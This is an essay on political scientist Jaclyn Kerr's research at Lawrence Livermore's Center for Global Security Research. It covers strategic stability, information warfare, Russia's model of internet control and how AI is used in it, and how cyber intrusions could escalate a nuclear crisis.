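# Jaclyn Kerr's work at Livermore's Center for Global Security Research on AI, information conflict and strategic stability

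## Kerr's role at the center and the meaning of strategic stability

Jaclyn Kerr is a political scientist who studies how governments use digital technology to control their own populations and compete with other states. From 2016 to 2019, Kerr was a postdoctoral fellow at the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR), the policy research arm of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a California laboratory that designs nuclear weapons for the US government. The center's staff wanted to know whether new technologies, such as artificial intelligence (AI), could upset the balance that discourages nuclear-armed states from attacking one another. Kerr led the work on cyber operations and information conflict, in which states use true or false information against each other. Colleagues wrote the center's reports on AI and nuclear deterrence.

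### The center and Kerr's post

Livermore founded the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR) in 1996 to connect scientists and engineers with national security policymakers. According to its *About* page, the center focuses mainly on deterrence, assurance and strategic stability, with particular attention to conflicts that could turn nuclear. All of its work is unclassified. Much of it consists of workshops for invited officers, officials, academics and engineers, and the staff publish a summary after each one.

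Kerr's training was partly technical. The Brookings Institution's *Jaclyn A. Kerr*, a curriculum vitae, lists a Stanford degree in mathematics and Slavic languages, two jobs as a software engineer, and a Georgetown doctorate on how authoritarian governments regulate the internet. At CGSR, Kerr "led work on cybersecurity, cyber domain strategy, and information conflict", according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' biography, *Jaclyn Kerr*. A profile from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, *Jaclyn A. Kerr*, also lists digital authoritarianism and the security implications of emerging digital technologies. The reference to emerging digital technologies is the closest these biographies come to linking Kerr's Livermore work to AI.

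In 2019 Kerr advised the staff of the US Cyber Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to review cyber policy, and then spent a year at the State Department as a science and technology fellow. Since 2020 Kerr has worked at the National Defense University, the Pentagon's graduate school in Washington. The Brookings Institution also lists Kerr as a nonresident fellow.

### Who wrote what

Kerr organized two CGSR workshops. The first brought together more than 80 experts from 10 countries in February 2018, and *Cyberspace, Information Strategy and International Security* (Kerr, Loss and Genzoli, 2018) summarizes the discussion. The second drew about 80 people from 11 countries in July 2019, and *Strategic Competition in Cyberspace* (Kerr, Campbell and colleagues, 2019) summarizes it.

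CGSR held the AI workshop between the two, in September 2018, with a partner organization, Technology for Global Security. Gasser, Loss and Reddie (2018) summarize it in *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence*. Kerr did not co-write the summary, and Kerr's curriculum vitae does not list the event, though it includes even panels that Kerr only moderated. Kerr may have attended, since people rarely list meetings they only attended, but there is no documented role.

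On November 14, 2018, Kerr spoke about cyber conflict at the center's annual deterrence workshop. *Multi-Domain Strategic Competition* (Durkalec, Gasser and Shykov, 2019) is the write-up of that workshop. In July 2019, Kerr moderated a CGSR roundtable on digital coercion and emerging technologies. The clearest AI entry in Kerr's vita from these years is a March 2019 panel on AI in China and Russia, held outside the center.

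Kerr was an author, rather than a note-taker, on three other works. Kerr (2018), in *The Russian Model of Internet Control and Its Significance*, described how Moscow manages online opinion. Lin and Kerr (2017), in *On Cyber-Enabled Information Warfare and Information Operations*, set out a theory of conflict waged through information. Kerr and Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, kept revising the paper until its publication in an Oxford handbook (2021). It is unclear whether the paper is a CGSR product, because the online version gives Kerr's affiliation as Georgetown, while Stanford's notice of a draft, *On Cyber-Enabled Information/Influence Warfare and Manipulation*, places Kerr at Livermore. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr (2020), in *Crisis Stability and the Impact of the Information Ecosystem*, asked how social media and false information could affect a nuclear crisis. They first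 presented that work at Stanford two weeks before the AI workshop.

| Date | Document | Named authors | Kerr's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017, revised to 2021 | Paper on information warfare | Lin and Kerr | Co-author |
| February 27–28, 2018 | Summary of workshop on cyberspace and information strategy | Kerr, Loss and Genzoli | Organizer, speaker, first-named author |
| September 20–21, 2018 | Summary of workshop on AI | Gasser, Loss and Reddie | None documented |
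| November 13–14, 2018 | Summary of deterrence workshop | Durkalec, Gasser and Shykov | Speaker on cyber conflict |
| December 21, 2018 | Paper on Russian internet control | Kerr | Sole author |
| July 10–11, 2019 | Summary of workshop on cyber competition | Kerr and Campbell, with seven others | Organizer, speaker, first-named author |
| February 2020 | Chapter on crisis stability | Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr | Co-author |

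The workshop summaries do not establish Kerr's position or the center's. Participants in 2019 spoke on a not-for-attribution basis, so their arguments could be reported but their names could not. Both cyber summaries carry a notice that the views belong to the participants and not to CGSR or the laboratory. Gasser, Loss and Reddie attached a similar notice to the AI summary and extended it to the Department of Energy and the US government. A phrase like "some participants argued" also does not show how many people agreed. Kerr spoke at both cyber workshops and may well have made some of the arguments in the summaries, but a reader cannot tell which. By contrast, Kerr is the sole author of the Russia paper, and the laboratory's standard disclaimer only separates the author's opinions from those of the government.

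### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for weapons that would let them do so. Specialists dispute the exact definition, but it usually combines two ideas from the Cold War. Crisis stability means that rivals feel no pressure to attack first once a confrontation has begun, and arms race stability means that they feel no pressure to build up their nuclear forces beforehand.

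The economist Thomas Schelling gave the first full account of crisis stability in 1960, and Acton (2013) retells the argument in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*. If each side's missiles could destroy many of the other's before launch, each side has a reason to fire first and knows that the other does too, so the fear of being hit becomes a motive to attack. Schelling claimed that this fear could start a war when relations were already close to breaking down, but never that it was the main cause of war.

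Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr describe the same thing as a gap between the payoffs for striking first and striking second. The gap affects how likely an attack must seem before a leader prefers to strike first. W is the value to the leader of waiting when no attack comes, F the value of striking first, and S the value of being struck, with W the best outcome and S the worst. If the leader puts the chance of an imminent attack at p, striking first looks better when F > pS + (1 − p)W, or p > (W − F)/(W − S). Suppose W = 0, F = −50 and S = −100. The leader then strikes once an attack seems more than 50% likely. If the opponent has missile submarines that no first strike can reach, striking first is almost as ruinous as being struck. F drops to −90, and the leader waits until an attack seems more than 90% likely. This is why strategists value a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear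 attack and still retaliate.

Cold War analysts built far more elaborate models along these lines, and Acton thinks the models had some use. But they covered what was easy to measure, such as the hardness of silos and the accuracy of missiles, and left out panic, bad advice and misread signals. Acton thinks crisis stability requires weapons that give no advantage to whoever shoots first, but that such weapons aren't enough to ensure it.

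Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in arms talks with Russia, distinguished three uses of the term "strategic stability". In the narrowest, it means that states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. More broadly, it means the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and in the broadest use it means peaceful relations across a region or the world. Acton wrote that Russian officials used the term "like some form of diplomatic spackling paste". He found that US officials fairly consistently preferred the narrowest sense, though they rarely defined it.

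Acton proposes an even narrower definition, under which a relationship is stable if neither side has or sees a reason to change its nuclear posture out of fear that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. If a state losing a conventional war fired one nuclear weapon to frighten its enemy into stopping, Warner's narrowest sense would count that as instability, but Acton's would do so only if the state fired because it expected a nuclear attack.

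The definition combines the two Cold War parts, crisis instability and arms race instability, because both come from fear of a first strike and differ in how quickly a state responds. A frightened state might launch within minutes or days, raise its alert level within hours or days, move existing weapons over months, or build new systems, such as mobile missiles, over years. The United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases in 1978 after two Soviet missile submarines came close to the East Coast. Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that Washington had examined a first-strike plan the year before. Acton acknowledges that fear of a first strike has not yet led to nuclear use. It has led to all the other steps, some of which created new dangers.

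Acton's first reason for defining strategic stability so narrowly is practical, since different routes to nuclear use need different remedies. If the danger is fear of attack, governments can make forces harder to destroy, protect command systems, improve early warning and open crisis hotlines. If the danger is a weak state that relies on nuclear threats to hold off a stronger neighbor, those measures do little, and the remedy may be to narrow the conventional imbalance or give up talk of regime change.

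The other reason is that the two aims can conflict. Some US strategists want adversaries to fear a disarming American strike because they think this fear will deter aggression. In exchange, they accept a somewhat higher risk of panic in a crisis. Acton does not settle whether they are right, but he objects that a term covering every motive for nuclear use hides this tradeoff.

The international relations scholar David Yost raised a serious objection, pointing out that Soviet leaders never accepted the American theory and went on building weapons in the 1970s, long after they could be sure of retaliating. Acton replies that the theory predicts when fear will start a build-up, not when the build-up will stop. A state can also feel pressure to strike first without accepting any theory about that pressure. Elbridge Colby, who co-edited the book containing Acton's chapter, raised another serious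 objection. At a discussion hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2013), he argued that a narrow focus on preventing nuclear use can weaken the effort to deter major conventional attacks. This is a fair warning about policy, but it has little bearing on the definition, because Acton treats the effectiveness of deterrence as a separate test that a nuclear strategy must also pass.

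The narrow reading of strategic stability is still in use. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), a chapter on how different countries interpret the term, takes Warner's narrowest sense as its baseline. The narrow reading also mattered at Livermore, where Loss's *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop* (2018) put Acton's chapter first on the reading list for the AI meeting.

### Deterrence by punishment and by denial

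Deterrence means discouraging an attack. Deterrence by punishment does this by threatening retaliation, for example with missile submarines on patrol. Deterrence by denial makes an attack too unlikely to succeed to be worth trying, for example by hardening computer networks. Nuclear deterrence between great powers rests mostly on punishment, so it depends heavily on forces that can survive a first strike.

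Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr point out that if crisis stability were perfect, so that no confrontation could end in nuclear use, nuclear weapons would no longer deter anything below the nuclear level. An aggressor could start a conventional war without fearing nuclear escalation. Deterrence depends partly on the risk of losing control, so a government cannot maximize both stability and deterrence.

"Cyber deterrence" is a looser term. Kerr, Loss and Genzoli recorded in 2018 that some people use it for discouraging cyberattacks by any means, and others for using cyber operations to discourage attacks of any kind. It can also refer to either a strategy or the strategy's intended result. Participants could therefore disagree about whether cyber deterrence works while talking about different things.

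### Why the old concept fits less well

Schelling's reasoning assumed two rivals whose main weapons were nuclear. Gasser and colleagues reported uncertainty at the AI workshop about how much of it applies to a world with several major powers, where limited wars seem more likely and states also compete in cyberspace and outer space.

Cyberspace complicates strategic stability because calculating the outcome of a first strike requires some idea of what each side can do. Satellites can count missile silos, but only the attacker can see a prepared cyberattack, and revealing it usually lets the victim fix the vulnerability. Outer space poses a different problem because conventional and nuclear forces both depend on satellites and networks, so an attack meant to blind an army in a local war might look like preparation for nuclear war. Participants at a January 2018 CGSR meeting thought US strategy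 for space had been slow to develop since the 1990s, according to the center's summary, *Space in 21st Century Conflict* (2018).

Acton's definition covers part of this. It includes non-nuclear weapons that could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces or ability to operate them, so a cyberattack on a nuclear command system would fit. It excludes much of what Kerr studied, such as election interference, which does not by itself make a government fear for its missiles. Yet participants at the February 2018 workshop argued that cyber operations could undermine strategic stability by wearing down a country's sources of power over time, a much wider use of the term than Acton's. The center's documents use "stability" in more than one sense, so a claim that a technology "threatens stability" is hard to interpret without knowing which sense applies.

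In a two-way rivalry, each power can measure its forces against one opponent, but among the United States, Russia and China, a missile defense or strike system that Washington builds with one rival in mind also changes what the other's forces must be able to survive. The three powers also don't share a definition of strategic stability. Acton noted that many Chinese writers tie it to balance and symmetry, and so doubt that the classic theory applies to a relationship as unequal as China's with the United States. Durkalec and colleagues recorded the view from the deterrence workshop that there was little evidence the concept had guided Russian or Chinese competition in cyberspace, space or AI.

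Brad Roberts, the center's director, later surveyed the large literature on these technologies in *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, Multi-domain Complexity, and Strategic Stability* (2021), and described most of it as an effort to understand and reduce the risks. Kerr's own contribution started from a part of the problem that weapons counts leave out. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr argue that each side has to judge the other's capabilities and intentions from the information it receives, and that a rival can try to corrupt that information.

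## Information warfare and Kerr's forecast of how Russia would use AI

Herbert Lin and Kerr define information warfare and influence operations (IWIO) as the deliberate use of information against an adversary to confuse or mislead it, and perhaps to influence its choices. The word "warfare" is a little misleading, because although IWIO is hostile, or at least takes place between parties whose interests don't align, neither international law nor domestic institutions treat it as war.

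### Operations that target minds

A typical cyberattack exploits a software flaw to steal data or stop a machine from working. Information warfare and influence operations mostly use the technology as its designers intended, so a false story reaches readers through the same feeds and buttons as a true one. Lin drew this contrast in a set of briefing slides, the National Academies' *On Cyber-Enabled IWIO (Information Warfare and Influence Operations)* (2017). These operations damage people's knowledge and confidence but leave their computers working normally. Lin explained in Stanford FSI's *Greatest cyber threat to democracies in 'brain space'*, an article about a draft of the joint paper, that in the most complete victory the losing side willingly adopts the winner's political goals.

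Lin, whose name alone is on the slides, divided the operations into three types:

- Propaganda operations repeat simple, emotional messages to a large audience, often mixing truth with falsehood, to move opinion in the attacker's favor.
- Chaos-producing operations aim only to disorient, as when paid commenters post reports of disasters that never happened. The messages don't have to agree with one another, so the attacker can produce them quickly and in bulk.
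- Leak operations publish embarrassing secrets, and the breach of secrecy itself attracts attention.

Leak operations blur the contrast with cyberattacks, because someone usually has to break into a system to get the secrets. Kerr and colleagues recorded that participants in the 2019 workshop distinguished "hard" cyber, which interferes with computer systems, from "soft" cyber, which uses working systems to spread information and influence people. US strategists had concentrated on hard cyber. They understood security as keeping data confidential, intact and accessible, and a fake activist page on Facebook threatens none of those things. Russian operations combined the two, for example by stealing emails and then leaking them to steer press coverage.

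Some participants wondered whether the United States should combine them as well, while others worried about democracies copying their rivals. Kerr raised the same worry in a talk at Oxford in November 2019. According to *Jackie Kerr Examines Conceptual Challenges of Cybersecurity and Information Security*, from Oxford University's Centre for Technology and Global Affairs, Kerr argued that Western governments had promoted internet freedom abroad while treating cybersecurity as the protection of infrastructure and military networks. That left them without a coherent way to think about information as a threat. Officials had begun calling influence campaigns "cyberattacks" before working out what the new meaning implied, and Kerr thought they might drift into thinking better suited to non-democratic countries.

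States used false information long before the internet, so Lin and Kerr had to explain what had changed. They point to fast connections among huge numbers of people, a high degree of anonymity, communication unaffected by distance or borders, and the low cost of publishing. Lin's slides add the loss of intermediaries such as editors, the ready supply of personal data and the poor security of many systems. These features let a troll respond to an event within minutes, while a government waits for legal review. They also let people with fringe views find each other and appear more numerous than they are, and let a campaign show contradictory messages to different groups without the groups noticing.

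The rest of the explanation is psychological. In a later article, *Developing Responses to Cyber-Enabled Information Warfare and Influence Operations*, Lin (2018) restates the joint paper's claim that systematic biases in human judgment are the root of the problem. One is confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and accepting evidence for existing beliefs. The slides also list fluency bias, a preference for whatever is easy to process, and the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems truer the more often people hear it. Strong emotion worsens these biases because people examine welcome arguments less strictly than unwelcome ones.

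### Why democracies might be more vulnerable

Lin and Kerr begin their argument about democracies by noting that no country can match the United States in conventional war, so its adversaries look for other ways to compete. Cyberattacks are one option, but US forces are as capable there as anyone's. IWIO is more attractive because the United States is not especially good at it and, in Lin and Kerr's view, is particularly vulnerable to it. IWIO also stays below the level of violence that would justify a military response.

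In theory, informed citizens in a democracy argue with one another and gradually separate truth from falsehood. If biases regularly defeat that process, and the internet lets a foreign government exploit them cheaply, then open debate can spread errors instead of correcting them. A democratic government also has limited means of stopping this. Private companies run most of the platforms, and Lin's slides cite the First Amendment, US rules against official information operations that might mislead Americans, and a habit of drawing a sharp line between war and peace.

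Free societies also find it harder to retaliate in kind, because an authoritarian government controls more of what its citizens read and their opinions have less effect on its decisions. Lin and Kerr conclude that some countermeasures could help modestly, but that free societies have no good way to counter IWIO on a large scale.

Lin called the shortage of remedies the weakest part of the joint paper and tried to improve on it. Detection is the first difficulty, because people persuaded by a campaign think their new opinions are their own. Intelligence analysts would have to judge whether a foreign government was behind a shift in opinion, and half the country might see that judgment as political. Labels on disputed stories help only readers who stop to think about them. Lin was more hopeful about "inoculation", which warns people about a false claim and rebuts it before they encounter it,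 but presented it as a subject for research and did not claim that it would work across a whole country.

The legal constraints and the difficulty of retaliation are real, but I find the argument weaker on vulnerability, which also depends on whether the campaigns change what people believe or do. Lin conceded in the slides that an effect on an election is hard to prove, and thought the main result of Russian interference was greater political polarization. In Lin's view, information warfare and influence operations would be decisive mainly where small margins matter.

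### How much influence operations persuade

The best test of Russia's 2016 campaign gives little support to Lin's claim about polarization. Eady, Paskhalis, Zilinsky and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users before and during the campaign for *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election* (2023). They matched the answers to posts from the accounts each person followed, including accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a St. Petersburg troll farm. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the agency's posts, and strong Republicans saw the most. Users saw far more posts from news organizations and politicians than from the agency. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

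The study covered only Twitter and did not measure the effect of the stolen Democratic emails, which reached voters through ordinary news coverage. It is therefore good evidence against a large effect from Russian tweets, but much weaker evidence about leak operations.

AI could change the result by making the messages more persuasive. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared real propaganda articles from covert foreign campaigns with articles on the same themes written by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Among more than 8,000 Americans, about 24% of those who read no article agreed with the propaganda's main claim. Agreement was about 47% among those who read the original articles and nearly as high, about 44%, among those who read the AI versions.

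Later experiments tested persuasion through conversation. In one, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by as much as 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point. The models were most persuasive when their replies contained many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

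*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Hause Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reported similar tests around real elections. (Hause Lin is not the Lin who co-wrote with Kerr.) In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the measured effect of traditional political ads. Effects in Canada and Poland were closer to 10 points.

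These effects are large for political persuasion, but the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot. A covert campaign has to find its own audience, and the Russian accounts of 2016 mostly reached people who already agreed with them. AI has made persuasive messages much cheaper to produce, but the experiments don't show that it can get undecided people to read them.

### The Russian model of internet control

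Kerr's 2018 paper on Russia examined domestic information conflict in "hybrid regimes", non-democratic governments that still base part of their legitimacy on elections and legal rights. These governments have reason to fear online criticism, which can turn a fraudulent election into a mass protest. But open censorship exposes their democratic claims as false. Kerr argued that Russia avoided this problem, especially after the protests of 2011 and 2012, by shaping online debate while leaving most of the internet open.

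Vague laws helped Russia control online speech. Russia introduced a blacklist of websites in 2012, and a 2014 law let officials block sites immediately for inciting "extremism or riots". They used it against leading opposition outlets during the annexation of Crimea. Another law required bloggers with more than 3,000 daily readers to register and follow media rules. Officials rarely enforced such laws systematically, but a few prosecutions were enough to make everyone else careful. Pressure on owners had a similar effect. Pavel Durov, who founded the social network VKontakte, lost control of the company in 2014 and said this was because he had refused to hand over user data and block opposition pages.

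The government backed its legal pressure with surveillance. A system called SORM required service providers to install equipment that let the security services monitor internet traffic, and from 2014 the government extended this requirement to social media platforms. When it wanted to deny involvement, the state could rely on youth groups, independent hackers, paid bloggers and networks of hijacked computers.

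In Kerr's account, Russia differed from China most in the effort it put into producing content. After a missile brought down Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, pro-government sources spread many competing explanations, which left people unsure whether anyone could know the truth. Trolls filled political hashtags with harmless entertainment. Kerr also suggested that the prosecution of the punk group Pussy Riot helped split the protest movement. Western outrage drew attention to the group's progressive views, and a broad coalition against corruption began to look like a campaign for causes that many of its supporters didn't share.

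Kerr warned against treating all this as a master plan. Some of it may have happened because Russia had failed to build stronger censorship. Its attempt to block Durov's next company, the messaging service Telegram, failed badly in 2018.

Kerr then argued that the techniques would spread, because a government that learns to confuse its own critics can use the same methods on foreigners, and other hybrid regimes can copy a system that costs less than China's. Participants in the 2019 workshop likewise observed that many non-democratic governments try techniques on domestic opponents first. The domestic and foreign methods clearly overlap, since both include trolls, leaks and deniable hackers, but it is less clear which came first. Kerr dated early Russian operations abroad to the conflicts with Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008, before the main expansion of control at home, so the learning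 probably went in both directions.

The claim about copying has held up better. In *Russia's new digital authoritarianism*, Zavadskaya (2026) reports that countries in Central Asia, Latin America, Africa and elsewhere have adopted Russian surveillance systems such as SORM.

### The forecast and what happened

At the end of the paper, Kerr asked whether AI would finally give Russia the thorough censorship it had struggled to build. Kerr thought that "if the content production and limited censorship approach continues to prove effective", Russia would more likely use AI for more precise targeting, more emotional manipulation, and more believable and effective propaganda. It would use the same tools at home and abroad.

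Kerr expected a government's existing habits to determine what it did with AI, a less common view then than it may seem now. The introduction to Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (2019), a volume to which Kerr contributed, instead emphasized how well AI suited all-encompassing surveillance.

The condition in the forecast did not hold for long. Zavadskaya dates the period of selective censorship from 2012 to 2018, which means Kerr described the system in the last month of that period. A 2019 law gave the state a legal basis for controlling traffic centrally, and participants at that year's workshop thought it would bring Russia closer to China. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian providers slowed Twitter, then blocked both it and Facebook by early March, according to OONI's *How Internet censorship changed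 in Russia during the 1st year*. Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025) found that by 2025 Russians could rarely reach Instagram, Facebook or YouTube without a virtual private network (VPN) to get around the blocks.

The authorities then went beyond blocking particular sites. OSW's *The Great Russian Firewall* (2025) describes regular regional shutdowns in 2024 and 2025 during which only services on a government-approved list still worked. RTÉ's *How Putin's regime is throttling the internet in Russia* reports that in 2026 Russia banned WhatsApp and gradually blocked Telegram, which more than 100 million Russians had used. *Russia moves closer to a state-controlled internet*, from the Stockholm Institute of Transition Economics, found the same rise in censorship across three separate datasets. It describes Russia separating from parts of the global internet gradually,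 rather than in a single nationwide blackout.

Kerr had left open whether Russia would converge with China. Russia has clearly moved in that direction, though not mainly because of AI. The state gained its new power largely by installing equipment at internet providers that can inspect and filter traffic. Zavadskaya describes a "control trap", in which tighter controls damage ordinary services, people find ways around the controls, and the authorities tighten them further. During the shutdowns of March 2026, even some approved banking and government services stopped working. Authoritarian governments may be better protected against foreign influence than democracies, as Lin and Kerr argued, but Russia's controls have also disrupted services at home.

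The part of the forecast about propaganda abroad has been more accurate. In August 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that were promoting a fake think tank supposedly based in Israel. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes AI-generated social media posts, plagiarized academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

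OpenAI described a second, more serious case on October 8 in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. Russian operators ran a false research center in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. Lin warned about this sort of forgery in 2018, citing a case in which hackers stole a journalist's emails and altered some of them before publication.

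AI did less of the work than Kerr's forecast might suggest. Local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, wrote much of the center's published research. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write progress reports for a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But OpenAI can see only how people use its own models, so the operators may have produced other material elsewhere.

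The same report covered an Iranian campaign that used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The campaign's AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention. In both operations, a false identity that editors or employees trusted seems to have mattered more than the volume of text.

The experiments and these cases therefore give reasonable support to Kerr's prediction of more believable propaganda. The prediction of precise targeting has less support, because personal tailoring added little in the British experiments. Factual claims were also more persuasive than other approaches in those experiments, which fits poorly with Kerr's emphasis on emotion, though a chatbot conversation is very different from an angry post in a social media feed. The least certain part of the forecast is that Russia would use the same AI tools at home and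 abroad, because OpenAI's cases concern campaigns aimed at foreign audiences and reveal little about what Russians see.

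## How cyber operations and false information could escalate a crisis

Most cyberattacks and influence campaigns happen in peacetime and do not bring states close to war. Participants in the 2018 and 2019 Livermore workshops also asked what the same operations might do during a confrontation between nuclear-armed states. In both years they discussed inadvertent escalation, in which one side intensifies a conflict without meaning to.

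### Why cyber deterrence is difficult

Deterrence by punishment works only if the other side knows what will provoke a response. States have not made this clear in cyberspace, and Kerr and colleagues wrote in 2019 that past behavior gave little guidance. The United States had recently responded to Iran's downing of an American drone with a cyber operation, but that single case did not establish a general rule.

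The threat also has to be believable. A cyber capability that nobody has seen in use is easy to doubt, but revealing it gives the opponent a chance to block it. Using the capability helps only somewhat, because often only the attacker and the victim know that anything happened. Even the victim may not know whether the attack worked as planned, what message the attacker meant to send, or whether it was deliberate.

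Access is also easy to lose. To threaten to shut down a power grid, a state normally needs a hidden way into the grid's computers, and a routine software update can close that route. The threat would then be empty, perhaps without the state realizing it.

The problem with deterrence by denial is that attacks cost little and attackers often can't tell how good the defenses are, so they may as well try. Some participants replied that AI and "active defense" could shift the balance toward defenders over time. Active defense means going beyond one's own network to identify and stop an attacker. At the 2018 workshop, participants discussed a bill in Congress that would have let victims of hacking do this, possibly with automated tools.

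Gasser and colleagues recorded that AI already seemed to be helping attackers map and penetrate an adversary's networks faster. It could also help defenders spot malware, but the hope that it would favor defenders was largely a guess. Automation might also weaken control over escalation, though participants left that question open in 2018. A program that disables a foreign server within seconds may act before any official has considered how the server's owner will react.

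Some participants in 2019 thought deterrence was working better than this suggests. Hostile states keep most of their cyber operations in the grey zone, below the threshold of armed conflict, and these participants took that as a sign that the threat of military retaliation restrains them. Others emphasized how much those states were gaining in the grey zone, which would be reason enough to stay there even without that threat.

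### An intrusion into nuclear command

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are in a standoff over an island, and one state's technicians find foreign malware in a network that carries orders to its nuclear forces. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), an article about a possible crisis between the United States and China, reports that analysts particularly worry about this kind of discovery.

A state that finds malware in its nuclear command network may not know whether the intruder is spying, sending a warning by letting the malware be found, or preparing to block launch orders at the start of a war. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that states have reasons to enter such networks both to gather intelligence in peacetime and to disable nuclear forces in wartime. A warning is also plausible, since a participant in the 2018 workshop reported that China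 was exploring whether a cyber "shot across the bow" could deter wider military action. Examining the malware may not reveal the intruder's purpose, because access that lets an intruder read messages may also let it block them. Kerr and colleagues reported in 2018 that intelligence gathering, signaling and preparation for attack are sometimes indistinguishable.

Discovering the malware makes an attack seem more likely. It also makes waiting more dangerous, because a state that loses contact with its forces may be unable to retaliate. In Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr's terms, it widens the gap between the payoffs for striking first and striking second. The leader in the earlier example would strike only if an attack seemed more than 90% likely. If fear of the malware lowers the value of being struck from −100 to −120, that threshold falls to 75%. The numbers are only illustrative, but an intrusion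 could create pressure to attack in this way even if the intruder never meant to use the malware.

The victim has less drastic options, such as raising the alert level or letting commanders fire without orders from the capital. These steps protect its ability to retaliate, but they make accidents more likely, and the intruder may mistake them for preparations to attack.

In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) argues that how much an intrusion matters depends partly on the network's design. If all orders pass through one command center, a single breach could threaten the whole arsenal and give the victim a reason to escalate deliberately. If the network is complicated and also serves conventional forces, the greater risk is a misunderstanding or an accident, since the intruder may have been interested only in the conventional forces. Schneider also thinks weak nuclear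 states would need less provocation to escalate. In its 2022 nuclear law, North Korea threatens a preemptive strike if its leadership judges that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming.

Participants in 2019 also noted that the intruder may be the only one who knows it can disable the other side's systems, which encourages brinkmanship. The intruder may push harder because it expects to win, while the victim, unaware of the weakness, sees no reason to back down.

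### The dispute over persistent engagement

US Cyber Command announced persistent engagement in March 2018, three weeks after Kerr's first workshop. Under this approach, American operators continually contest adversaries in cyberspace, including outside US networks. Many workshop participants had complained that earlier policy was too cautious and that Russia had faced few consequences for interfering in the 2016 election. An early operation abroad targeted the Internet Research Agency, the troll farm involved in that interference. Stockton (2021), in *Defeating Coercive Information Operations in Future Crises*, reports that Cyber Command prevented the agency from targeting Americans just before the 2018 midterm elections.

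By the 2019 workshop, participants could list drawbacks as well as benefits of constant cyber operations. Such operations show resolve and can achieve strategic effects without armed conflict, but they can also exhaust the operators and use up capabilities faster than the government can replace them. Some participants thought rivals would gradually learn from repeated contact which actions were acceptable, while others feared it would make offensive operations normal everywhere. Allies might see a double standard if the United States operated in their networks but objected when they operated in American ones.

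The dispute that matters most for a nuclear crisis was about signaling. US strategy still relied on deterrence for armed conflict but used persistent engagement below that threshold. Some participants worried that the victim of an intrusion could not tell which strategy it served, and that the confusion would be especially dangerous in a crisis. Others replied that the choice of target would make the purpose obvious.

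The reply is convincing for operations against a troll farm, which nobody would mistake for a military target. But it fails for a nuclear command network because, as Lindsay's account implies, a state has reason to break into one both to spy in peacetime and to attack in wartime. Persistent engagement therefore probably blurs deterrence around systems that are valuable in both peace and war, though it need not do so in general.

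One remedy would be for governments to say which systems they will stay out of. Participants in 2019 criticized states for refusing to set such limits, and some thought diplomatic talks would be worthwhile even if they only forced governments to clarify their red lines. But a promise to stay out of nuclear networks would mean giving up valuable intelligence, and rivals would struggle to verify compliance.

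### Evidence that cyberattacks rarely escalate

Participants at the 2018 workshop also heard about more reassuring research, in which people in experiments had been reluctant to answer cyberattacks with other kinds of force, perhaps because they feared losing control of events or setting a bad precedent. Kerr and colleagues did not name the study. A likely source is the work of Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, two political scientists who were researching cyber escalation together. Another possibility is the research that The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, described that April. That research used war games and survey experiments, and found that cyber operations might moderate crises because they let states manage escalation "in the shadows".

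Historical evidence also supports this. In a study for the Cato Institute, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. They found few attempts at a dramatic, decisive blow, and concluded that attacks neither provoke nor deter further attacks.

This finding is less encouraging for supporters of retaliation, because a cyberattack too mild to provoke a response may also be too mild to change the opponent's behavior. The Washington Post made a similar point about the Trump administration's plans to retaliate against hackers, but reported that Kreps and Schneider were more optimistic about those plans than Valeriano and Jensen.

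Restraint also has limits. According to Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II*, an experiment by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave found that the responses Americans support depend heavily on how much harm a cyberattack does and who launched it. Most real attacks have done little damage, so calm reactions to them are weak evidence of how a government would react to a much worse one.

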